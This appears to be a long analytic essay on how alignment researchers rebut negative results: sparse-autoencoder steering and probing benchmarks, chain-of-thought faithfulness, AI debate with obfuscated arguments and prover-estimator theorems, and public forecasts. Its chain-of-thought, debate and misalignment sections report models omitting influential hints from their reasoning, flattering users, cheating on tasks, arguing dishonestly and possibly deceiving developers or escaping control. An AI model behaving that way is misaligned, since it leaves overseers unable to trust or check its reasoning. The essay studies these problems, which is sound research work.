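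Their own filter keeps the features that most change the model's confidence in its next word. It did better than the output score on all three models, with 0.328, 0.289 and 0.399 in the same order as before. But they tried several subsets of features for each SAE, some with only one feature, and kept the subset that steered best, so some of the advantage is probably luck. They also found that more understandable SAEs did not gain more from filtering (correlation −0.07), which is further reason to doubt that an SAE's understandability explains how well it steers.

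### Blaming the labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published what they called a partial rebuttal. They suspected that many features steer well, but toward a concept other than the one on the label. If a feature labeled "baseball" promotes sports in general, steering with it can produce an answer about tennis, which the judge will mark down.

They replaced the Neuronpedia labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured the share of words in a post on which the feature was active, and guessed that the post had a given tag if that share passed a cutoff. They scored each feature-tag pair by how often these guesses were right and how many of the tagged posts they caught. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

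Jørgensen and Hansen are unusually clear about how they set this method's several free parameters. They tuned the method by hand on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, using the forums on academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They checked how well the chosen features steered, adjusted the settings and tried again. The results were particularly sensitive to two settings, one of which was the minimum number of posts. They held out layer 17 and the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics until they had finished tuning.

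Steering scored clearly higher than in AxBench, and on several forums it matched LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen report that the effects were mostly similar across forums. Prompting still scored higher, but most of the gap disappeared when only the concept rating was counted, so the features brought in the right topics but made the text somewhat less fluent or less faithful to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of controlled damage, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

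They also ran a control that makes their gain easier to trust. When they steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using Neuronpedia's labels for them, they got roughly the scores AxBench had reported. Their judge and procedure therefore didn't inflate the results by themselves, which may have happened in the first rebuttal.

Jørgensen and Hansen set the steering strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues did the same for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for the choice, since they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions per feature, and they always scored a strength on answers they had not used to pick it. This procedure is a sound precaution against overfitting, and it may also have produced slightly better strengths.

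The explanation also has good prior grounds, because the critics had suggested it themselves before anybody had the Stack Exchange results. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore did not make up the complaint about labels to suit their data, and the held-out layer and forums are evidence that they did not merely tune the method until it worked.

Results on the held-out forums don't show how much the choice of concepts affected the score. AxBench scored the SAE on a fixed list of 500 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's method searched a forum's tags and kept the ones that best matched some feature. It did this on the held-out forums too, so the concepts tested there were also ones that suited the SAE. If the SAE has a good feature for "dinosaur" and none for "inheritance tax", only "dinosaur" will count toward the score.

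The SAE-A row in the AxBench table suggests that being able to leave out concepts matters a lot. Wu and colleagues had also used labeled examples to find features, with a different measure of the match, but they had to find one for every concept on the list, and their steering results did not improve. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the SAEs used and how simple the concepts were, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a method that can skip concepts when it has no good feature for them has an obvious advantage over one that can't.

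The choice of concepts also undermines the comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where LoRA was tested on the Neuronpedia concepts, and compared it with SAE scores on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than a long machine-written description. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags. The SAE features matched the score LoRA got on a harder set of concepts, which is less than the paper's title implies.

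They considered whether simpler labels had merely made the judge's job easier, and replied that this would not explain why features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. That reasonably addresses the worry about the judge but not the one about selection, because a method that keeps only the best-matched concepts should close the same gap.

The judge also made mistakes. With an ornithology feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a plain little bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept. Mistakes like this may lower the scores of features more than those of prompts, because a feature often brings in related ideas without naming the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to be more generous on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge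 was biased.

In the test furthest from the original setting, Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs trained by another team, and report in an appendix that they did not manage to steer the model well. Layer 17 and the four extra forums provided new data, but from the same model and the same website. Llama was a new setting, like Pizzochero and Ratti's second hospital. The Llama SAEs may be worse, but a defender who says so is blaming another auxiliary hypothesis and needs to test that one too.

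### What became of the earlier explanations

Jørgensen and Hansen also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The output score, which was the whole of the first rebuttal, made only a modest difference. They had used very sparse SAEs, with about ten features active at once, but denser ones steered about as well.

The sparsity result is strong direct evidence against the suggestion that SAEs steered poorly in AxBench because they were too dense. It shows that the correlations Wang and colleagues measured were a poor basis for explaining AxBench, though it doesn't contradict them, since they were about which SAEs steer better at a given density.

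The result on the output score is less damaging than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen used a threshold of 0.001, a hundred times lower than the one behind the headline figures in the first rebuttal. At 0.001, Arad and colleagues found gains of only 27 percent at layer 20 and 7 percent at layer 31. Those figures suggest the effect should be modest, especially among features that another test has already screened.

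A more serious conflict concerns how to find a good feature. Arad and colleagues concluded that the texts that activate a feature do little to predict whether it will steer well. They also found that output scores are typically close to zero in the first half of a model. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mainly by the texts that activate them, including at layer 17 of 42, and many of those features steered well. When they gave both the selected features and random ones their old Neuronpedia labels, the selected features still steered better, even without the output score. They found this surprising, because a feature active on posts about baseball need not cause a model to write about baseball.

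The two findings may be compatible. Arad and colleagues looked at the single words that activate a feature most strongly, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active through much of a post. A feature that responds to the word "primary" is quite different from one active throughout a discussion of schools. If this explains the difference, the first rebuttal was right that many features don't steer but wrong about how to recognize the ones that do. Labels also can't be the full explanation, because the selected features did better under their old labels too.

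### A reply in verse, and a rival

Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, answered the third rebuttal with a joke song, *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), posted on June 9, 2026. It is written as a rap battle, with one verse against SAEs and another against the causal methods that Potts's own side prefers. Potts mocks SAE research in general but doesn't dispute any of Jørgensen and Hansen's numbers.

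One of Potts's notes to the song is relevant to the rebuttal. SAEs were supposed to have the advantage of needing no labeled data, but Potts writes that in practice researchers introduce supervision by adjusting the set-up until they get what they expected. Jørgensen and Hansen use supervision openly, in the form of thousands of tagged posts. The natural comparison is therefore with another method that uses labels, such as difference in means, which anyone could calculate for each tag from the same posts.

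The methods competing with SAEs have also improved. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which shares four authors with AxBench, introduced a steering method that substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. The method also withstood attacks that get around a prompt telling the model to avoid a concept. Steering through activations may therefore have a future even if SAEs turn out to be a poor way to do it. A defense of SAEs now needs to compare them with this newer method as well as with the LoRA score from January 2025.

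### Separating the explanations

None of the three teams predicted an experiment's score before running it, and their experiments changed several things at once. Distinguishing between the explanations would take little work.

The labels are the easiest to isolate, because turning up a feature to a given strength has the same effect whatever its label. A researcher could take the features that AxBench tested, write new labels from tagged posts without looking at any steered text, and ask the judge to rate the same answers under the old and new labels. The researcher would have to choose the strength again for each label, on separate instructions. If labels were the main problem, the average at layer 20 should rise well above 0.19. If it stays at 0.19, most of those features don't steer toward anything a label could describe.

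To test the choice of features, the researcher has to keep the concepts fixed. Someone who has not looked at the SAE could list 200 concepts. Each method would then choose a feature for every concept and score 0 where it had none. Arad and colleagues should expect that, among features that match a concept equally well, those with an output score above 0.1 steer much better than the rest. If their filter works only by removing hard concepts, its advantage will mostly disappear. Running the same test on dense and sparse SAEs would also settle the question of density.

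Prompting, LoRA and difference in means should be tested on the same 200 concepts with the same judge, and every method that can use the tagged posts should have them. If difference in means also rises to about 0.6, easier concepts explain much of the third rebuttal's success. It would also be worth putting random directions through the same filters. Nobody thinks random directions are concepts the model uses, so SAEs could match their score even if the core claim were false.

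## Three other rebuttals: a narrower claim, a new experiment and a proof

SAEs disappointed on AxBench in early 2025, and they also did worse than a much simpler method at recognizing harmful requests. Some defenders responded to the second result by narrowing their claims about SAEs. In disputes about two other alignment methods, defenders of one answered with a new experiment and defenders of the other with a mathematical proof.

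### SAEs fail a test that their own developers chose

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had put much of its effort into SAEs, reported results on detecting when a user wants something harmful, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and the test prompts used different jailbreaks from the training prompts. Other prompts looked harmful but were innocent, for example because they only asked the model to copy a harmful text in capital letters.

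Smith and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads every activation in a layer, with probes that read only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on the new prompts, because a probe with few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single SAE feature didn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

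The SAEs also seem to have lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, the probes' score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones.

This failure is more damaging than one on a task picked by critics would be, because the team wanted SAEs to succeed and had a reason to expect success. But that reason may have been bad. Smith and colleagues listed several things that could have gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAEs may represent those concepts badly or miss some of them, or they may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. The team suspected a mixture of these, and admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe.

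The team could have used any of these explanations as a rebuttal. Instead, it cut back its work on SAEs, citing its own result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). It still predicted that SAEs would be useful in some situations, especially for investigating mysterious failures. In its own project, for example, the team found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed such differences from the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

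### The "discover unknowns" defense

A few months later, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a general defense. It argues that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. SAEs had failed at tasks where the researcher names a concept at the start, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge, and uses the method to detect, add or remove it, but had succeeded at tasks where the researcher asks a question and gets a concept as the answer.

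One of their two main successes is a method for generating hypotheses about text. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of, say, news headlines, pick out the features that predict how many people click, and have a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models. In the other, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and further experiments supported that.

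Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing which results were positive and which negative, so its fit with those results is an accommodation. Of the five tasks they sort, detection, steering and unlearning had gone badly, while hypothesis generation and the study of models' workings had gone well. There are ten ways to choose two tasks out of five, so an irrelevant distinction that singled out two tasks would have a one in ten chance of matching the successes. Someone who considered ten such distinctions would have about a 65 percent chance of finding one that matched.

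The distinction has independent grounds, though. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activations, so a probe trained on plenty of labeled examples should gain little from the SAE. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat as a way of adding a named concept. Neither advantage helps a researcher who can't name the concept. Smith and colleagues had already expected SAEs to be useful for exploration, so Peng and colleagues did not invent the idea to defend SAEs.

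The defense implies that SAEs will do better than other methods at discovery. It implies less about known concepts, because Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may become competitive there too, and cite the filter of Arad and colleagues as a promising sign. Repeated defeats at discovery would therefore count against them, but a future success at steering would not.

Some evidence of such a defeat already existed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method is to look at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe. Peng and colleagues list Kantamneni and colleagues' paper among the negative results on known concepts, yet they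 also recommend using SAEs to discover accidental correlations. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong alternative. A comparison with weak alternatives therefore gives the defense only mild support.

### Tracing two kinds of bad behavior to one feature

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, which looks like a success for the defense. They studied one model that had become broadly misaligned through training to give inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts (35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second). They then estimated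 how much each SAE feature had contributed to the bad answer rather than the good one.

The same feature ranked first in both studies. It promoted words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. When they strengthened it in a well-behaved model, misalignment rose by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent, the largest effects of any feature they tested. Their method did not look specifically for provocative language, and they were surprised that one feature could cause both problems.

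Peng and colleagues could not have used this result to draw their distinction, so it counts as a prediction in the sense of use-novelty. The result supports the claim that SAEs can discover something unexpected, but it is much weaker evidence that they do this better than other methods. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their chosen features only with other SAE features. Giving a language model the 183 pairs of answers might have revealed that the bad ones were inflammatory. A researcher could also have used difference in means to get a direction for each model, then checked whether the two directions were similar. If either method had revealed the connection, the SAE would have been unnecessary.

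The success also bears on a different core claim from the one that AxBench threatened. To explain why a model misbehaves, an SAE has to find something the model actually uses, and the steering experiments are evidence that it did. It doesn't have to do this to help find out which headlines people click on, because a researcher can check a proposed hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again. Peng and colleagues see this as a strength, because a faulty feature then does little harm. But it also means that good hypotheses about headlines would be almost no evidence that SAEs reveal how a model works internally, just as the lie-detecting probe's success with an encyclopedia attached would be almost no evidence of an internal signal of truth.

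### How well do random features do?

If an SAE finds real concepts, it should do much better than one whose features are largely random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. In the first, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest. In the second, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, they let each decoder direction move but kept it close to its random starting point.

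The soft-frozen version came close to an ordinary SAE on every measure. It scored 0.87, compared with the ordinary SAE's 0.90, for how well a language model could describe its features. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, for editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

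That conclusion seems right for the descriptions, but the soft-frozen features are less random than they sound. Each one had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This still allows a feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to its starting direction. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could learn features much closer to concepts than random directions would be.

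The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they did worse on some measures. One standard SAE reproduced 85 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 58 percent for the version with a frozen decoder and 60 percent for the one with a frozen encoder. On editing facts, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while standard SAEs scored about 0.73. But when a probe could use only one feature, the frozen decoder matched the standard SAE in at least one comparison, at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which is the same problem as choosing the best of many layers, but on a much larger scale.

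Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues raises more doubt about the "discover unknowns" defense. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four designs of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may not apply to real models. Still, somebody looking for unknown dangers in a model probably cares most about the rare features.

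Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They also didn't test whether SAEs are useful for discovery. Someone could do so by repeating the headline study or OpenAI's with a fully frozen SAE in place of the trained one. If the frozen SAE found equally good hypotheses, the method would still discover things, as the defense claims, but not for the reason the defense gives.

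### Hints that models use but don't mention

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reveals how the model reached its answer, people can check it for signs of trouble. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that the chain of thought often leaves out something important. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the model switched to A because of the hint, its reasoning often didn't mention the professor.

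A reader commenting on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* replied that these hints were too easy. A model runs its whole network once for each word, or piece of a word, that it writes, and following a professor's advice takes so little work that it can happen within a single run. The reader was more hopeful about harder cases, where a model can't do the reasoning without writing it out. Planning to deceive its developers during training might be one such case.

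If this explanation is right, models should omit a hint from their reasoning less often as it gets harder to use, and should nearly always reveal it when they can't use it without writing. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues to questions that models couldn't feasibly answer without them. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it.

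There was good reason to believe the explanation before the test, because a model can do so little computation per word that we would expect some tasks to require written steps. METR's experiment also went beyond the original data, so it is much more like Omar's rebuttal of the failed probe than Ruth's.

However, part of this result was almost guaranteed. METR looked at clues that a model could use only by reasoning in writing, so some trace of that reasoning had to appear in the text. Suppose a clue gives the right option as the letter whose place in the alphabet is 391 divided by 17, minus 21. A model that can't work this out in one step will write down the division, and a monitor will detect it. The prediction could still have failed, because the reasoning might have been too terse or garbled for the monitor to interpret. So the experiment mainly supports the claim that when a model needs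 to reason in writing, a monitor can interpret the reasoning.

METR also used a standard that is easier to meet. Anthropic's researchers looked for a mention of the hint, whereas METR asked whether a monitor could work out from the text that the model had used a clue. A model that writes out the division without saying that it is following a clue would pass METR's test but not Anthropic's. The easier standard can't explain everything, because METR also found evidence that monitoring detects more complex reasoning more reliably, as the explanation implies. The cleanest test would apply both standards to the same set of easy and hard hints.

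In another rebuttal, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text could record everything that happens in a large network. On questions that take several steps, many of the chains that had failed for omitting a hint were faithful by other measures, more than half in some models. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints much more often when they can use more computation to answer.

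The finding about budgets is informative because it doesn't follow from the idea that a model can use easy hints without writing about them. It suggests that some hints go unmentioned for lack of space. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful is less helpful to someone who wants to catch a biased model. If a model recommends a drug because the prompt mentioned that the user works for its manufacturer, leaving out that fact is a serious failure whether we call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful.

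None of this work overturns the original result. Models still leave out influences that are simple enough to act on without writing, and some of those matter, including flattery and crude ways of cheating on a task. METR's result supports a narrower use of written reasoning, as a way to notice complicated plans. Even that use may not last, because a stronger model can do more without writing and may no longer need it for clues that required it in 2025, so researchers would have to check each new model. The original test is also becoming less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, used the hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to check for omissions.

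### An error that neither side can find

In AI safety by debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question that is too hard for a person to judge directly. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human judge. Proponents hope this will let a person supervise arguments too long to read, because a debater who knows of an error can lead the judge to it.

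In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem with this hope. They had people debate physics questions under rules like these and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two large primes nobody knows how to find. A quick test proves that the number has prime factors. A dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by claiming that there are none below a certain number and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, nearly every piece the judge examines will contain no factor.

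In an ordinary subject, the dishonest debater can get a similar effect by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. The argument soon contains some false claims, and the debater may not know which. Random checks don't help much, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

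The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano published honest arguments about physics that had around 30 steps with less than half written out. If an argument needs 60 independent steps and each is 99 percent certain, the chance that all of them are right is 55 percent. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws".

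### The theorem

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed new rules to deal with the problem. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each claim is, not find the error. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that claim until the last round, which is settled by human judgment. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's mistakes.

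In the RSA example, suppose the prover splits the range into ten parts, one of which contains a factor. The estimator can give each part a 10 percent chance of containing it. Whichever part the prover picks probably contains no factor, in which case the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part into ten again, the estimator will be off by about one point. The prover gains little because it doesn't know which part contains the factor either.

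The theorem assumes two things about honest arguments. The honest prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is.

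Take a conclusion that rests on three claims. If it needs all three, then ρ is 3, because an error in any one of them is enough to overturn it. If any two would do, then ρ is 1.5, because it takes two errors. For a debate with d rounds, the theorem guarantees that

honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average reward ≤ P(its answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an allowance that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. The first line holds for nearly all questions that meet both assumptions, whatever the estimator does. The second holds for every prover, honest or not, provided that the estimator responds well, and it doesn't require either assumption.

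If η is one hundredth of 1 / ρ^(d+1), a prover that is right 80 percent of the time can earn at most 0.81 of that unit, while an honest one earns about a whole unit. Training that successfully maximizes reward should therefore favor honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with this η, and if both assumptions almost always hold, the prover's best strategy gives the right answer more than 95 percent of the time.

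Stability also determines how many debates are needed to get a useful signal, a number that grows roughly as ρ^d. With ten rounds, that is about 58 debates for the argument in which any two of three claims suffice, and 59,049 for the one that needs all three, which is no better than searching the entire argument.

### Why a proof needs no forecast

Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew about obfuscated arguments and built their rules to defeat them. This is pure accommodation, but it doesn't weaken the theorem. A valid proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whatever the researchers knew and however many sets of rules they tried first, so neither overfitting nor luck is a concern. The proof resembles Mayo's example of the class average, where the method is certain to reach a result that fits and can't reach a false one.

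All this depends on the proof being correct. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using the probability of each claim given the answers to others. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each claim taken alone. Anyone who had accepted the first version without checking had given it credit it didn't deserve. A reader who can't follow the mathematics needs some sign that the authors are reliable, as does a reader who can't inspect Omar's explanation.

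A proof can also achieve certainty by assuming a lot. Here, the definition of stability could be chosen to make the theorem true. This doesn't undermine the proof, because the condition is stated openly, but it gives the theorem something like Worrall's conditional support. The rules work if people can put honest arguments in a stable form. They handle roughly the exception that Barnes and Christiano had already made in 2020 for arguments that stay correct unless they have many flaws. They don't distinguish honest but delicate arguments from obfuscated ones and reject both, which is safe but means that an honest prover can lose.

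Later work has strengthened the theorem and clarified its limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the second debater either object that an argument is too delicate or pick a claim at random, with probabilities calculated to favor the claims that matter most. If the objection is justified, the first debater loses. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed a guarantee that holds only on average was the best one could hope for, but within months four of them had shown otherwise.

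Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they treat the human judge as a black box that returns verdicts. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism was therefore justified for delicate arguments. To do better, researchers will have to use some knowledge of how people judge, which existing theories of debate leave out.

### What the proof leaves to experiment

The theorem doesn't show how often its assumptions are true. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They also pointed out that experts are often right to be confident in a conclusion even when they couldn't write out every step in terms a layperson could check. In those cases the AI may know the answer without knowing whether all the smaller claims are true, so provability fails too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful.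 They suggest that delicate arguments may occur mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, and that arguments from messy evidence may usually be stable.

Proving that a good estimator exists also doesn't show that training will produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct theirs with a procedure that nobody could run, since each step requires the right answers. The estimator's guaranteed size also grows very fast with the number of claims in each round. One factor in the formula is about 500 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The rules of Li and colleagues may be easier to train with, because a debater's best strategy no longer depends on its opponent's, but they have offered a proof but no experiment. Both papers also assume that the human verdict in the final round is correct, although people sometimes make the same mistake repeatedly.

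Barnes and Christiano's physics questions would be a good first test. Experimenters could ask honest debaters to rewrite their long arguments using independent lines of evidence, so that no single step is essential, and then measure how much the new versions still depend on any one step. If most of the arguments still fail when one step does, the theorem will apply to few of the cases that caused the original problem. If the debaters can make the arguments robust, the next step is to train two models under the new rules and see whether a dishonest one still wins.

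## Public forecasts by alignment researchers

Defenders of SAEs, written reasoning and debate seldom published forecasts before running their experiments. Alignment researchers have argued about whether to expect forecasts from one another, and a few have made forecasts that anyone can score.

### What Ngo asked of Yudkowsky

In September 2021 two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed online how hard it would be to keep advanced AI under control. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that humanity would probably fail. He relied partly on expected utility theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest

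expected utility = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × value of the outcome

Yudkowsky expected that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would plan in roughly this way, which he thought would make it dangerous by default. In the published transcript, he and Ngo disagreed about what evidence such a theory needs. Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with it.

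Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had usually noticed the theory's consequences before anyone derived them. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. This is evidence even if it seems like common sense, because if evolution had not shaped our minds, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory implies that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another.

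Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence. But he said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet should yield nothing new about things we can check. Yudkowsky objected that a theory would fit any possible past equally well only if people derived its consequences incorrectly. Ngo answered that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived those consequences correctly.

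Yudkowsky's best argument was that we have only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He argued that anyone with expectations about advanced AI is generalizing from something, and that people who refuse to use a theory without forecasts will rely on theories they haven't stated. He said he had already lowered his confidence for lack of forecasts, and that he would have called the other side's hopes impossible if the question had been about thermodynamics. He also complained that Ngo had not asked for forecasts from a rival essay by Paul Christiano, which argued that AI would advance more gradually.

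Yudkowsky was right that a theory can earn credit from old facts, as general relativity did from Mercury's orbit. He had argued earlier, in *Einstein's Speed*, that a scientist who finds a strong mathematical regularity in old data can rationally believe it before anyone confirms a new prediction. But his old facts don't help much with the disputed question. Theories on which advanced AI would be easy to control also imply that people want some things more than others, as almost any theory of the mind does, so the likelihood ratio between them and his theory is close to 1.

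Ngo later explained that he wanted forecasts mainly to distinguish a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. One reader of the exchange offered a forecast about bacteria, which can often turn one chemical into another and back. If a bacterium uses its resources efficiently, we should be able to assign values to the chemicals so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. If a cell broke this rule, biologists should find that it gained some other benefit. Ngo welcomed the example. The forecast would fairly test whether the theory applies to evolved organisms, but its success would be only weak evidence about trained AI systems.

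### Forecasts they might have scored

In a later conversation, published in 2022, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky said that no particular predictions came to mind, and that his view of the future didn't imply he should be able to make them. That is reasonable, because a theory about where a process ends need not specify the steps along the way, but it also means that he can't claim credit for predicting them.

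Yudkowsky also gave credit for forecasts, and he asked his opponents for roughly what Ngo had asked of him. He counted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. The philosopher Eric Barnes would also give credit for backing a view publicly before the result. Yudkowsky said he would not be impressed by a graph drawn afterward to show that AI had progressed smoothly, unless people had used that graph at the time to predict the right capabilities.

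Ngo forecast that AI could do mathematics "shallowly", as it had learned to play Go. Yudkowsky had the same intuition, so no result in mathematics could have favored one of them over the other. They also hadn't said how to tell shallow thinking from deep.

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a forecast that was easier to score when he said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Companies now sell rides in driverless taxis, so the original forecast was wrong. The revised version could hardly have failed, because someone can be unsurprised by either outcome.

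One failed forecast is weak evidence of how accurate a forecaster is. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists more of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, but its author wanted to draw attention to the negative side of his record, so the list can't show how often he is right.

### Casper's ten forecasts

On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on SAEs might do. The paper came out later that month, and Casper scored the forecasts on the day of its release in *EIS XIII* (2024). The paper did the first three things, all of which Casper had given probabilities above 50 percent, and none of the other seven, all of which had probabilities below 50 percent.

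Casper also scored the paper. It earned 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was Casper's probability. Since it did three of the ten,

score = 3 − (sum of the ten probabilities) = −0.74

The probabilities must therefore have added up to 3.74, which means that Casper had expected the paper to do between three and four of the ten things. It did slightly less than that, which could easily be luck. For example, three forecasts at 90 percent and seven at about 15 percent also add up to 3.74. If those probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, a paper would still do three things or fewer about 44 percent of the time.

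The score doesn't measure Casper's skill either. Someone who gave all ten items 37.4 percent would have scored the same −0.74 without distinguishing likely items from unlikely ones. Casper put all ten on the right side of 50 percent, which is better evidence of skill, though how impressive that is depends on what other people would have predicted.

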